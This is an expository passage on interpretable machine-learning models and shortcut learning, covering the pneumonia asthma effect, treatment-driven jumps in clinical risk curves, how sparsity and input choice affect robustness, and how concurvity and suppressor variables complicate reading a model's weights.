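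Other graphs exposed oddities in how the hospitals had recorded their data. The curve for heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, the range that includes most healthy people. This led Caruana and colleagues to check the data, and they found that no patient had a recorded heart rate in that range. For 91% of patients the column contained a zero, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it. The 1997 report had already explained this coding in a note under its list of variables, so a careful reader would have known about it without the graph.

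The coding affects the meaning of other inputs too. Blood urea nitrogen, a measure of waste that the kidneys should remove, was also zero for most patients, and the model assigned these patients a lower risk. Caruana and colleagues took this as a sign that doctors don't usually order the test for people who seem healthy. If so, the model was partly using the doctors' impression of the patient, and its predictions could be wrong in a hospital that ordered the test for everyone.

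The age curve was harder to interpret. Risk jumped slightly at 67 and again at 86, then fell above 100. Caruana and colleagues proposed that the first jump might reflect retirement, which can change a person's activity and health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artifact of fitting the model. They thought the fall above 100 was probably not real, because the data included very few people of that age.

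They also warned against treating the graphs as causal. The graphs accurately show how the model makes its predictions, but those predictions rest on correlations, and adding or removing an input would change the curves of correlated inputs. A jump in a curve could come from overfitting, another recorded variable, an unrecorded one, or a real cause. They said only that the graphs provide "a window into the data" and raise questions that need further analysis. The asthma explanation is better supported than the others because doctors had considered it, but nobody had yet tested it against treatment records.

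### Jumps and dips at round numbers

In 2022, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues published *Death by Round Numbers and Sharp Thresholds*, which began a systematic search for the traces that treatment decisions leave in risk curves. An expanded version followed in 2025 as *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. The 2025 paper uses four datasets: the pneumonia dataset from the 1990s project and three successive versions of MIMIC, a database from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. The MIMIC datasets contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospitalisations that involved intensive care. The researchers trained an EBM on each dataset to predict death.

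They looked for two kinds of anomaly. The first is a discontinuity, where risk suddenly jumps or drops at a particular value of a measurement. The second is a "counter-causal" dip, where risk falls as a patient's condition gets worse. To see how treatment could produce both, let $u(x)$ be the risk of an untreated patient whose measurement is $x$, $t(x)$ the risk of a treated one, and $p(x)$ the fraction of patients at $x$ whom doctors treat. If treatment depends only on the measurement, the risk in the data is

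$$r(x) = (1 - p(x))\,u(x) + p(x)\,t(x)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the risk of death is 5% times $x$ without treatment and 15% for everyone with it. Treatment then helps any patient with $x$ above 3. If the guideline sets the treatment threshold at 5 and doctors follow it strictly, patients between 3 and 5 run an unnecessary risk. Observed risk climbs to 25% just below 5 and drops to 15% just above it, so a patient at 4.9 is more likely to die than a patient at 5.1, despite being less ill.

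If doctors follow the threshold loosely, the cliff becomes a hump. For example, if the fraction treated rises steadily from 0% at $x = 4$ to 100% at $x = 6$, observed risk peaks at about 21% near 4.5 and declines to 15% at 6. Lengerich and colleagues ran eight simulations of this type, combining four assumptions about how treatment helps and two ways of applying a threshold, strictly or loosely. All eight showed jumps, humps or both, although the underlying risk rose smoothly.

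To find such shapes in real data, they wrote two automatic tests. The test for discontinuities takes each jump in a fitted curve and replaces it with a straight line between the neighbouring points. It then measures how much worse the straightened curve explains the observed deaths:

$$T = \log P(\text{outcomes} \mid \text{curve with jump}) - \log P(\text{outcomes} \mid \text{straightened curve})$$

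A large positive value is evidence of a real jump. The other test looks for places where a curve changes direction, but reports only peaks, because a valley usually marks the healthy range of a measurement, with danger on both sides. The researchers supplied the medical knowledge behind this choice. They also refitted each model on 100 random resamplings of the data to see which details were stable and which depended on a few patients.

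| Measurement | Dataset | What happens to the risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | Pneumonia | Rises abruptly as pressure falls below 80 mmHg |
| Blood urea nitrogen | Pneumonia | Climbs steeply from 30 to 40 mg/dL, then stays level up to 80 |
| Creatinine | Pneumonia | Falls above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney failure |
| Creatinine | Latest MIMIC | Peaks between 3 and 5 mg/dL, then falls sharply |
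| Sodium | All three MIMIC versions | Rises above 145 mEq/L, then falls from 150 |
| Age | All three MIMIC versions | Increases at 80; in later versions, jumps at 50, 55 and 60 have smoothed out |

Lengerich and colleagues also measured the effects that Caruana's team had noticed in 2015. In the pneumonia data, a history of chest pain reduced the odds of death by more than 30%, asthma by 20% and chronic lung disease by 18%. For a patient who otherwise had a 10% risk, asthma would lower it to about 8% and chest pain to about 7%. These moderate effects would rarely decide a prediction alone, but they could move patients near the cutoff into the group sent home.

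The sodium curve shows how a model could mislead a hospital even without a disease label such as asthma. High sodium is dangerous, yet patients with levels above 155 had a lower risk of death than patients at 145, the top of the healthy range. A hospital that used such a model to set priorities might divert treatment from the patients who need it most. Lengerich and colleagues describe a worse possibility for creatinine, in which an automated system aims for the low-risk range and recommends keeping a patient's creatinine high.

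For the pneumonia data, the claim that treatment causes these shapes is based on their positions at round numbers and on how doctors would expect risk to change without treatment. The latest version of MIMIC provides better evidence because it records treatments. Doctors give more water and electrolytes at the level where the risk from high sodium begins to fall. Their use of continuous dialysis, which takes over some of the kidneys' work, increases sharply at creatinine levels of 3 and 6. The increase at 6 fits the fall in risk at high creatinine, but the increase at 3 fits the theory less well because it comes at the start of the range where risk is highest.

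Changes over time also support the treatment explanation. In the oldest version of MIMIC, the risk associated with blood urea nitrogen rose steeply between 20 and 35 and then levelled off. In newer versions, the rise is much smaller. Kidney disease itself probably did not change within a few decades, but treatment did. The creatinine dip became stronger, which Lengerich and colleagues attribute to more effective care for the sickest patients.

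They suggest from this that hospitals could save lives by giving the same care to patients with moderately high creatinine. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the dip itself. People on long-term dialysis can live with very high creatinine and may enter intensive care for another reason, while someone with a moderately high level may have kidneys that have just begun to fail. The two groups would then differ in more than their treatment, and earlier dialysis might not help the second. Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that only prospective studies can establish the causal links, and that sparse data could produce some of the jumps. Three of their four datasets also come from a single hospital.

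### Noticing a pattern and explaining it

Four kinds of readable model learned the asthma effect from this project's patient data: the rule learner, logistic regression, the 2015 GAM and the later EBM. Lengerich and colleagues found that the effects of asthma, chest pain and lung disease did not depend on the model type or estimation algorithm. This is strong evidence that readability alone does not prevent this kind of shortcut. The asthma effect was a real pattern in the records, and training rewarded every model for using it. Caruana blames the data and the training signal rather than the learning algorithm.

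The same cases support the claim that readable models expose shortcuts, but they also show that clinicians play an important part. Caruana remarks that nobody needs a background in medicine to doubt that asthma protects people from pneumonia, but it took doctors to explain how the pattern could be real and why it would mislead an admission decision. The creatinine problem is harder to spot, because a falling curve looks wrong only to someone who knows that high levels indicate failing kidneys. The code released with the threshold study, AdaptInfer's *Death by Round Numbers* (2022), includes a statement that guiding treatment requires both intelligible models and medical knowledge to judge whether the analysis has corrected for all the relevant confounders.

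Medical knowledge alone had not been enough either. The doctors on the 1990s project could presumably have said something useful about chest pain, but nobody asked them because no model had shown the effect. The question came up only about twenty years later, when a more detailed readable model showed it.

This evidence is limited. Caruana co-authored the 1997 and 2005 project reports, the 2015 paper and the threshold study, and the story of the project meeting is his recollection. The team never used the rejected networks on patients, so nobody knows how much harm they would have done. The project also didn't test whether a separate group of doctors, given a network's predictions but not the rule, would have discovered the asthma effect.

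## Does a readable form keep a model from learning a shortcut?

Four kinds of readable model learned the asthma effect from the pneumonia records. We can't tell from one set of records whether readable models always do this, but the way training works gives a reason to expect it. Researchers have since tested this on simulated data, where they know in advance which patterns are misleading.

### What training rewards

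Training picks one function $f$ from the set $F$ of functions that the model's form allows:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in F}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

For a neural network, $F$ contains almost any function of the inputs, while for a GAM it contains only sums of curves. A readable form makes $F$ smaller but doesn't change the data or the loss, so the same columns still predict the outcome. If one column holds a shortcut, a GAM's $F$ includes functions that use it, and the best of these will fit the training data better than functions that ignore it. The formula does not depend on why a column predicts the outcome. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes this point about the bird photographs, where the model receives pictures and labels but no information about what defines each kind of bird.

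A restricted form prevents a model from learning any shortcut that the form cannot express. Imagine two clinics of equal size, each with as many sick patients as healthy ones. The first uses scanner A for its sick patients and scanner B for the rest, and the second does the opposite. Neither the clinic nor the scanner predicts the diagnosis alone, but together they determine it. Boosted trees could learn this pattern, while a GAM with only single-input curves could not. The same restriction also blocks real interactions, such as the one between age and cancer in the pneumonia data. Adding pairwise terms removes the protection, and even without them a GAM can learn a shortcut from a single column, such as asthma.

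### An illustration with a penalty on size

Rule lists and scoring systems are restricted in another way, since their training penalises every extra rule or input. The following example, with invented numbers, shows why this penalty may favour shortcuts rather than remove them.

Suppose that half of all cases are positive. Three features reflect real causes of the outcome, and each matches it 80% of the time. A fourth feature, the shortcut, matches it 88.5% of the time in the training data. Given the outcome, the features err independently of each other. A majority vote of the three causal features is then right in

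$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or 89.6% of cases, slightly more than the shortcut. The learner minimises its error rate plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each feature it uses.

| Features used | Accuracy in training | Cost at λ = 0.03 | Cost at λ = 0.01 | Accuracy if the shortcut becomes a coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut alone | 88.5% | 0.145 | 0.125 | 50.0% |
| Three causal features | 89.6% | 0.194 | 0.134 | 89.6% |
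| Shortcut and two causal features | 92.3% | 0.167 | 0.107 | 80.0% |
| All four | 93.7% | 0.183 | 0.103 | 75.2% |

With a penalty of 0.03 per feature, the error plus penalty is 0.115 + 0.03 = 0.145 for the shortcut and 0.104 + 0.09 = 0.194 for the causal trio. The sparse learner picks the shortcut, even though it is less accurate, because that single feature carries most of the available information. With a penalty of 0.01, the best model uses all four features. It follows the causal features when all three agree and the shortcut when they don't, which a scoring system can express with two points for each causal feature and three for the shortcut. Both models are readable, and both do much worse than the causal trio once the shortcut stops working.

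No value of the penalty would lead the learner to choose just the three causal features, because replacing one of them with the shortcut gives a model of the same size with fewer training errors. Raising the penalty also doesn't consistently make the model more or less robust to the change. With a penalty between about 0.014 and 0.019, the learner chooses the shortcut and two causal features, and this model withstands the change better than either the smaller or the larger one.

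Because the features' errors are independent, the most accurate predictions come from adding up the evidence from each feature. A black box such as a neural network, given enough data, would make the same predictions as the four-feature scoring system.

The outcome depends on the shortcut being strong. If it matched only 75% of the time, the learner with a penalty of 0.03 would choose the causal trio instead. Sparsity removes weak patterns, so it helps only when the misleading patterns are weaker than the real ones. *Navigating Shortcuts* reports that models tend to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the misleading ones, as they are in the table. This may be common in practice, since hospital codes are recorded almost without error, unlike symptoms.

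Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, prove a related result about models that leave information out. They consider a college or employer ranking applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. An applicant's true merit depends on several features but not on the group, although fewer people in the disadvantaged group have the features that score well. A simple model ignores some features and gives applicants who differ only in those features the same score, their average merit. They prove that adding group membership to the simple model makes it more accurate and lowers the ranking of disadvantaged applicants, though it would add nothing to a model that used every feature.

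In their example, a college stops reading admission essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among applicants with the same grades, 60% of the advantaged group and 30% of the disadvantaged group wrote strong essays. While the college reads the essays, it has no reason to consider an applicant's group. Once it stops, group becomes the best remaining clue to essay quality, and using it penalizes disadvantaged applicants who wrote excellent essays. The theorem covers short decision trees, decision lists and models that use only a few of the available inputs. It does not cover a GAM that keeps every input, so the problem comes from discarding information rather than from readability in general, although rule lists and scoring systems become short enough to read by discarding information.

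### The simulated factory

Zapata Gonzalez tested readable models and black boxes on a shortcut whose origin was known. The data came from a simulated factory, with 8,000 production batches for training and 8,000 for testing. The task was to predict each batch's energy use from its size, its material, a productivity index and the number of workers (personnel). Personnel had no effect on energy use in the simulation, but it was a good predictor because batch size influenced both.

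Zapata Gonzalez trained six kinds of model on all the inputs. Three were readable: linear regression, a GAM without pairwise terms, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. The others were XGBoost, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a small neural network. All six gave substantial weight to personnel. Zapata Gonzalez then trained a second version of each that followed the true causal graph, a diagram of which quantities influence which, so the model for energy use received only the direct causes of energy use.

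The ordinary test used new batches from the same factory. The second test was to predict how much energy the factory would use if every batch had 300 units. This is an intervention, because someone sets the batch size instead of observing it. The table gives the mean absolute error, in units of energy.

| Model | All inputs: test data | All inputs: intervention | Causal graph: test data | Causal graph: intervention |
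|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 259 | 16,522 | 173 | 656 |
| Symbolic regression | 873 | 68,490 | 162 | 546 |
| Linear regression | 872 | 67,071 | 11,134 | 10,012 |
| XGBoost | 4,015 | 18,592 | 4,160 | 1,199 |
| Random forest | 9,151 | 14,013 | 8,947 | 1,097 |
| Neural network | 2,351 | 68,350 | 14,808 | 966 |

The ordinary GAM was off by 0.2% of total energy use on test data and by 10.2% under the intervention. With the causal graph, its error under the intervention was 0.4%. Readability made no consistent difference among the ordinary models. Ranked from best to worst under the intervention, they alternate between black boxes and readable models, from the random forest to symbolic regression. Test accuracy didn't indicate which models would do well under the intervention either, since the random forest was the least accurate of the six on test data.

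Symbolic regression behaved much like the sparse learner in the illustration. Its formula included productivity and personnel but left out batch size, a real cause of energy use. Changing the batch size therefore could not change the formula's predictions, which helps explain why symbolic regression did worst. A manager who read the whole formula could have concluded that cutting staff would save energy.

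A simple form may also encourage a shortcut by fitting the true relationships poorly. Linear regression's error on test data was 872 with all the inputs and 11,134 with only the true causes. A linear formula cannot fit the curves and interactions in the true relationships, and personnel probably made up for some of what it missed. If so, the rigid form made the shortcut more useful. But the neural network also did much worse on test data without the extra inputs, so rigidity may not be the whole explanation.

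The comparison favours the causal models in two ways. First, they received the true graph, which nobody has outside a simulation, and Zapata Gonzalez did not test what happens when the graph is wrong. Second, the causal models updated every quantity that batch size affects, while the ordinary models received the new batch size with the old personnel numbers. Such combinations are impossible, because a factory that changed its batches would also change its staffing. Some of the ordinary models' error therefore comes from out-of-date inputs, and the table doesn't show how much. Still, a person who changes only one input in a readable model to see what would happen makes the same mistake.

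Zapata Gonzalez repeated the comparison on four benchmark datasets, which are also simulated and come with known causal graphs. The scores are median errors across the datasets, with error measured as a percentage of the total size of the true values, after rescaling. On test data, the ordinary GAM scored 24.3% and the causal one 25.0%, so ignoring the non-causal inputs slightly reduced accuracy. Under interventions, the ordinary GAM did about as badly as ordinary XGBoost (112.3% and 112.2%), while their causal versions scored 104.7% and 104.1%. The causal versions of all six models beat the ordinary ones by at least six points, but the success is modest because all twelve models did worse than a model that always predicted zero, which would score 100%.

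*Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) comes closer to separating the effect of training from the effect of form. It compares an ordinary rule learner with a version that looks for features whose relationship to the outcome stays the same across environments, such as different places or periods. With models of ten features, the modified learner used more causal features than the ordinary one on four of six real datasets and about as many on a fifth. The ordinary learner did better than picking features at random on only two of the six. Both learners produce rules that a person can read, so the difference came from what the training rewarded.

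### Do simpler models hold up better when conditions change?

Simple models might still suffer less from shortcuts, because a model with only five rules has no room to memorise the exceptions to a shortcut. As *Navigating Shortcuts* points out, a very flexible model can use the shortcut for most cases and memorise the few training cases where it fails, so it can fit the training data without learning the relevant features.

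Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues for simple models in fields where relationships change over time, such as medicine and finance, on the grounds that a complex model fits fine detail that will soon be out of date. One test used 68,546 intensive-care stays from the MIMIC-IV database. Lukas trained a logistic regression and a neural network on stays from 2008 to 2014 to predict death in hospital, then measured their AUCs on later years without retraining.

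| Model | 2008–2014 (training data) | 2015–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, nine inputs chosen by experts | 0.733 | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Neural network, all numeric inputs | 0.954 | 0.740 | 0.760 |

A hospital choosing between the two models would have misranked fewer patients with the network, which remained more accurate in both later periods. Lukas counts the result in favor of logistic regression because its AUC hardly changed, while the network's fell by 0.194. The size of that fall is misleading because the network's initial AUC of 0.954 was measured on the stays it was trained on, so the fall reflects both overfitting and changing conditions. Scores on held-out stays from 2008 to 2014 would have separated the two effects.

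The lending test gives Lukas better support. A transformer, which is a type of large neural network, and a logistic regression with eight inputs were both trained on 75,088 loans made in 2011 and 2012. The transformer's AUC fell from 0.720 on those loans to 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. The logistic regression improved over the same interval. The reported figures imply that its AUC reached at least 0.694, so the simpler model predicted the later loans better.

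Lukas also collected published comparisons from other fields and judged that simple models won in eight of the ten fields with unstable relationships. Here, too, the winner is usually the model whose performance fell less. By score under changed conditions, the simple model was ahead in six fields, level in one and behind in three. Lukas chose the fields and describes the exercise as exploratory. In one field where the complex model did better, predicting psychiatric deterioration, Lukas suspects that it had learned shortcuts such as medication times that follow nursing shifts.

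*Epistemic Compression* also includes a simulation in which more complex models become less robust when the real signal is weak. Lukas defines complexity as the number of misleading features the model can use. The simulation therefore shows that access to more shortcuts makes a model less robust, which would be equally true of a GAM with more columns.

Medical studies that compare models at new hospitals or in later years give mixed results. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* describes one study in which boosted trees lost more accuracy than logistic regression when tested at new hospitals and in later years. But at a separate dialysis centre, boosted trees kept an AUC of 0.892 while logistic regression overestimated patients' risk. For coronary heart disease, a random forest's predicted risks stayed close to the observed rates over time, but the high risks predicted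 by logistic regression and XGBoost drifted away from them.

The meta-analysis *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events* reports a C-index, which is read like AUC, of 0.80 for logistic regression on validation data and 0.76 for more complex models. One explanation it gives is that complex models overfit small datasets. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* reports a similar pattern. Logistic regression fell from 0.783 in cross-validation to 0.710 on outside patients, while a random forest fell from 0.759 to 0.645. The outside sample was too small for this comparison to be conclusive, since the 95% interval for logistic regression ran from 0.600 to 0.820.

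Simple models overfit less on small datasets, but this does not protect them from learning a shortcut, which they can do as reliably as complex models.

### A test of form alone

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) gave a readable model and a black box the same inputs and tested how well each predicted outcomes in a region of the data left out of training. The readable model was a GAM with pairwise terms and smooth curves, and the black box was LightGBM, another system of boosted trees. For each dataset, a search program picked a connected region in the middle of the data that was hard to predict from the rest.

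Dimitriadis and colleagues measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in outcomes that a model explains, and compared how far each model's score fell below its normal level. The GAM's score fell less on 18 of 22 datasets. The average difference was 0.247, but two datasets account for more than half of the total, and the median difference is about 0.12. On one dataset the GAM did much worse: its $R^2$ fell by 0.87, compared with 0.20 for LightGBM.

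This is good evidence that a smooth additive form can help a model fill gaps in its data. A smooth curve tends to continue a trend across a gap, while a decision tree extends a flat step. The benefit may not apply to every GAM, because an EBM also builds its curves from trees. More importantly, the experiment excluded shortcuts by design. Dimitriadis and colleagues distinguish "diversity shift", in which the inputs are unfamiliar but the relationships stay the same, from "correlation shift", in which a misleading association from the training data weakens or reverses. They tested only diversity shift, but shortcuts fail under correlation shift. Smoothness doesn't help with that, because a smooth curve can also continue a misleading trend across a gap.

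Changes in real populations usually mix the two kinds. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on such changes, for example by training on voters from other American regions and predicting turnout in the South. The models generally lost accuracy, with AUC typically falling by between 0.003 and 0.060. Those that did better on familiar data also tended to do better on the new population, as earlier research had found for older kinds of tabular model. The study did not include readable models, but if the same relationship holds for them, a black box that starts with an advantage will often keep part of it, as Lukas's neural network did.

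### Simplicity or the choice of inputs?

Lukas's comparisons change two things at once, because the logistic regression is simpler than the neural network and also uses inputs that experts chose. Lukas gives the experts much of the credit, describing them as a filter that rejects misleading patterns before a model can learn them, as when a physician refuses to use the time of admission as a predictor. The filter isn't perfect, since the nine inputs for intensive care include length of stay, which nobody knows until the stay is over.

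To separate the two effects, a study has to vary the model's form and its inputs independently. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models* did this for predictions of live birth after fertility treatment. It found no difference in accuracy between logistic regression and boosted trees when both used the same few standard facts known before treatment. Boosted trees with more inputs did better than both, so the improvement came from the added information rather than the algorithm.

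In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) changed the inputs but kept the algorithms the same. They took 16 prediction tasks on subjects such as health, employment and voting, each with data from at least two populations. Using published research and advice from a medical practitioner, they selected a strict group of inputs that almost certainly cause the outcome and a wider group that plausibly do. For diabetes, the strict group had 4 of the 25 inputs, including education and former smoking, and the wider group had 17. They then trained boosted trees, neural networks and other models on each group.

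Carefully selecting causal inputs did not appear to protect models against changing conditions. On all 16 tasks, models given every input were at least as accurate as models given only causal inputs, in both the original population and the new one, allowing for statistical error. Their accuracy also usually fell no more between the two populations. On seven tasks, the strict causal group of inputs carried so little information that models using it essentially gave everyone the more common answer.

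Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets contained little for causal selection to protect against. They examined three of the tasks where models with all inputs had the largest advantage. Many of the non-causal inputs were not shortcuts, because their relationship to the outcome was almost the same in both populations. Several of the supposedly causal inputs had a relationship to the outcome that differed between the populations.

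Their own simulation makes the disagreement precise. The outcome is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the causal input, $\mathbf{r}$ is a set of non-causal inputs, and the noise has variance 1. In training, $s = 1$. Machlanski and colleagues fitted one linear regression to all the inputs and another to $x$ alone. When $s$ stayed at 1 in the test data, the regression on all inputs won. When it changed to −1, so that the non-causal associations reversed, the regression on $x$ won.

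A short calculation shows where the advantage changes hands. Let $v$ be the variance of $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, and suppose that $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with averages of zero. With plenty of training data, the expected squared errors are

$$\text{all inputs: } 1 + (1-s)^2 v \qquad\qquad x \text{ alone: } 1 + s^2 v$$

The two errors are equal at $s = 0.5$, so leaving out the non-causal inputs reduces the error only if their associations lose more than half of their strength. If $v = 1$ and the associations reverse completely ($s = -1$), the model with all inputs has an error of 5 and the model with $x$ alone has an error of 2. If the associations weaken to $s = 0.8$, the errors are 1.04 and 1.64, so the model with $x$ alone is worse. Both models are equally readable because both are linear regressions. The difference in error comes entirely from the choice of inputs and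 the change in $s$.

This reconciles most of the evidence. In Nastl and Hardt's study, the relevant relationships seem to have differed too little between populations for the shortcuts to fail. Nastl and Hardt name predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital as a task where causal methods may be useful, and the change in care would be large in that case.

Using fewer inputs can also create a misleading effect. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which an outcome rose with an input $X$ in every environment. A hidden factor influenced both, and its average differed between environments. When the researchers pooled the environments and fitted a linear regression on $X$ alone, the line sloped downwards. The model was very easy to read, but it had the direction of the effect wrong. Predictions for new environments improved when the researchers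 added a second input that carried information about the hidden factor. A developer might drop such an input to keep a model short.

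## Can a shortcut always be read off the model?

Readable models learn shortcuts much as black boxes do, so any advantage they have must come from letting people see the shortcut in the finished model. The asthma effect was easy to see because it was a single negative number in one column. Other shortcuts can be hard to find even when people can inspect every part of the model.

### Effects spread over several inputs

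Suppose a hospital records asthma through nine codes that nearly always occur together, such as a diagnosis, an inhaler prescription and a lung function test. A model learns that patients with these codes have a lower risk of death, by 0.9 in log-odds, which lowers a 10% risk to 4.3%. If the model puts the whole effect on one code, a reader sees a term of −0.9. If it gives each code −0.1, these patients get the same predictions, but the reader sees nine small terms, each of which would lower a 10% risk only to 9.1%.

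Some training methods favour the second version, which spreads the effect over several codes. Many of them penalise the sum of the squared weights, which is 0.81 for a single weight of −0.9 but only 0.09 for nine weights of −0.1. A penalty on the number of inputs instead keeps only one code. Its weight then shows the full effect, but the code may have a harmless-looking label such as "lung function test".

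The same spreading occurs in a real model. In their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues also trained a GAM with pairwise terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving. For one patient, the four largest terms were counts of inpatient visits in total and in the last 12, six and three months. They added 0.31, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.21 to the log-odds. Together they tripled the patient's odds of returning, but none alone raised the odds by more than 37%. Frequent admission is a sensible predictor, not a shortcut, and the terms' names make the overlap obvious. A model could divide a shortcut among four overlapping columns in the same way, even if their names didn't reveal the overlap.

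Statisticians call the underlying problem concurvity. It occurs when some curve $h_i$ of one input nearly equals a sum of curves of the others:

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j)$$

The shape functions of a GAM are then not unique. As Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, point out, one can add any multiple $\Delta$ of $h_i$ to one curve and subtract the matching amounts from the others:

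$$\sum_d f_d(x_d) \approx \big[f_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\big] + \sum_{j \neq i} \big[f_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\big]$$

The predictions barely change, but with a large enough $\Delta$ a falling curve can become flat or start to rise. Centring each curve at zero doesn't prevent this, because it only removes constant shifts.

A table of ordinary correlations can miss concurvity. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) give an example in which $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $x_2$ is its absolute value. Their correlation is zero, yet a V-shaped curve of $x_1$ reproduces $x_2$ exactly. They also found concurvity in a model of Californian house prices, where the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled each other. A reader would have seen two notable effects, but both inputs contributed little once they had corrected the concurvity.

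Curves are much more stable when inputs don't overlap. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared several ways of fitting an additive model to housing data and found that they produced very similar curves, even though some used trees and others smooth neural networks. But for average rooms and average bedrooms, which had a correlation above 0.8, the data determined only the sum of the two curves. A reader can therefore recover an effect spread across overlapping columns by adding their terms, provided they know which columns to add.

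Collecting more data helps only sometimes. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies models with one term for the wanted signal and another for a confounder. A larger sample can separate the two if they overlap only by chance in a small sample, but not if the confounder is visible in the input, like a mark on an image, because the overlap then exists in the whole population.

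### Concurvity regularization

Siems and colleagues propose a penalty that discourages overlapping curves. For a model with $p$ inputs, training minimises the usual loss plus $\lambda R$, where

$$R = \frac{2}{p(p-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\text{Corr}\big(f_i(x_i), f_j(x_j)\big)\big|$$

is the average strength of the correlation between two inputs' contributions. If one of the nine asthma codes carries the whole effect and the other eight contribute nothing, the codes add nothing to $R$, so the penalty tends to gather a scattered effect into one term.

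The penalty makes predictions somewhat less accurate. On the Californian data, it reduced $R$ from about 0.2 to 0.05 but raised prediction error from 0.59 to 0.66. The method also only works with models trained by gradient descent, so it doesn't apply directly to tree-based GAMs such as EBMs.

The penalty also does not reliably select the right input. Siems and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on $x_1$ but not on $x_2$. When the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the penalised model usually selected $x_1$. When they were identical, the choice was arbitrary. Across 60 training runs on the Californian data, the importance of longitude and latitude clustered around two values each. This suggests that different runs used different members of the pair, which someone who saw only one of the models could not tell.

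Zhang and colleagues add that the penalty measures only linear correlation. They tested it on two inputs with a correlation of 0.9 whose joint effect included an interaction. Strengthening the penalty lowered the correlation between the curves, but the curves still depended on each other nonlinearly, so a reader could not tell what each input contributed.

### Inputs with a large weight and no signal

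A reader looking for shortcuts can also raise a false alarm. Suppose that one sensor picks up a signal $s$ mixed with interference $d$, and a second sensor picks up only the interference:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad \text{so} \quad s = x_1 - x_2$$

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives an example in which a model predicts $s$ from two inputs, $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. The perfect model has weights of 1 and −1, so the inputs look equally important. But if $s$ and $d$ are independent, $x_2$ alone gives no information about $s$. It is a suppressor variable, an input that has no association with the outcome but improves predictions by removing noise from another input.

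Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a medical version, in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure depends on age. To add invented numbers, let normal pressure be 90 plus half the patient's age, and let the disease add 20. A reading of 130 is then normal at 80 and a sign of disease at 40. The best model computes

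$$\text{blood pressure} - 0.5 \times \text{age} - 90$$

and its negative weight on age seems to mean that old age protects people. Someone who knows the asthma story might suspect another treatment effect. In fact the disease is equally common at every age, and the age term only corrects the blood pressure reading. Without it, the model would flag healthy old people.

A suppressor can even have the largest weight in the model. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derive the best linear classifier for two noisy inputs of which only the first carries signal. If the noise in the inputs has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the weights satisfy

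$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the weights is −1.01, so the input without signal gets a slightly larger weight in absolute value than the input with signal.

Haufe and colleagues conclude that "glassbox" models share a basic limitation with post-hoc explanations. People want to use a model's weights to check it against expert knowledge, find confounders or choose what to change in the world. These uses all assume that an important input is associated with the outcome, but a suppressor can be important without that association. In hiring, for example, a nonzero weight on sex could mean that the model exploits a difference between men and women, or that it removes the influence of sex from another input. Haufe and colleagues accept that a sparse model leaves fewer inputs to investigate, but those inputs may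 still include suppressors. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) makes the stronger claim that such examples "refute" the notion that linear models are easy to interpret, and cites Rudin among those who hold it.

A defender of readable models can reply that the weight is correct. If the second sensor's reading rises by one and the first stays the same, the output falls by exactly one. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied SHAP-style explanations and argued that an explanation can describe either how the model behaves or how the data are structured, and that the right choice depends on the application. A weight is true to the model, and the dependence it describes matters in practice because the predictions fail if the second sensor breaks.

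The reply is sound, but it supports a weaker claim than advocates usually want. The weight on age or sex doesn't show whether the model is exploiting a misleading association, which is what someone looking for shortcuts needs to know. The weight may also describe a hypothetical change that never happens. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that methods that are true to the model routinely evaluate combinations of inputs that don't occur in practice, such as a patient who ages 40 years while their blood pressure stays the same.

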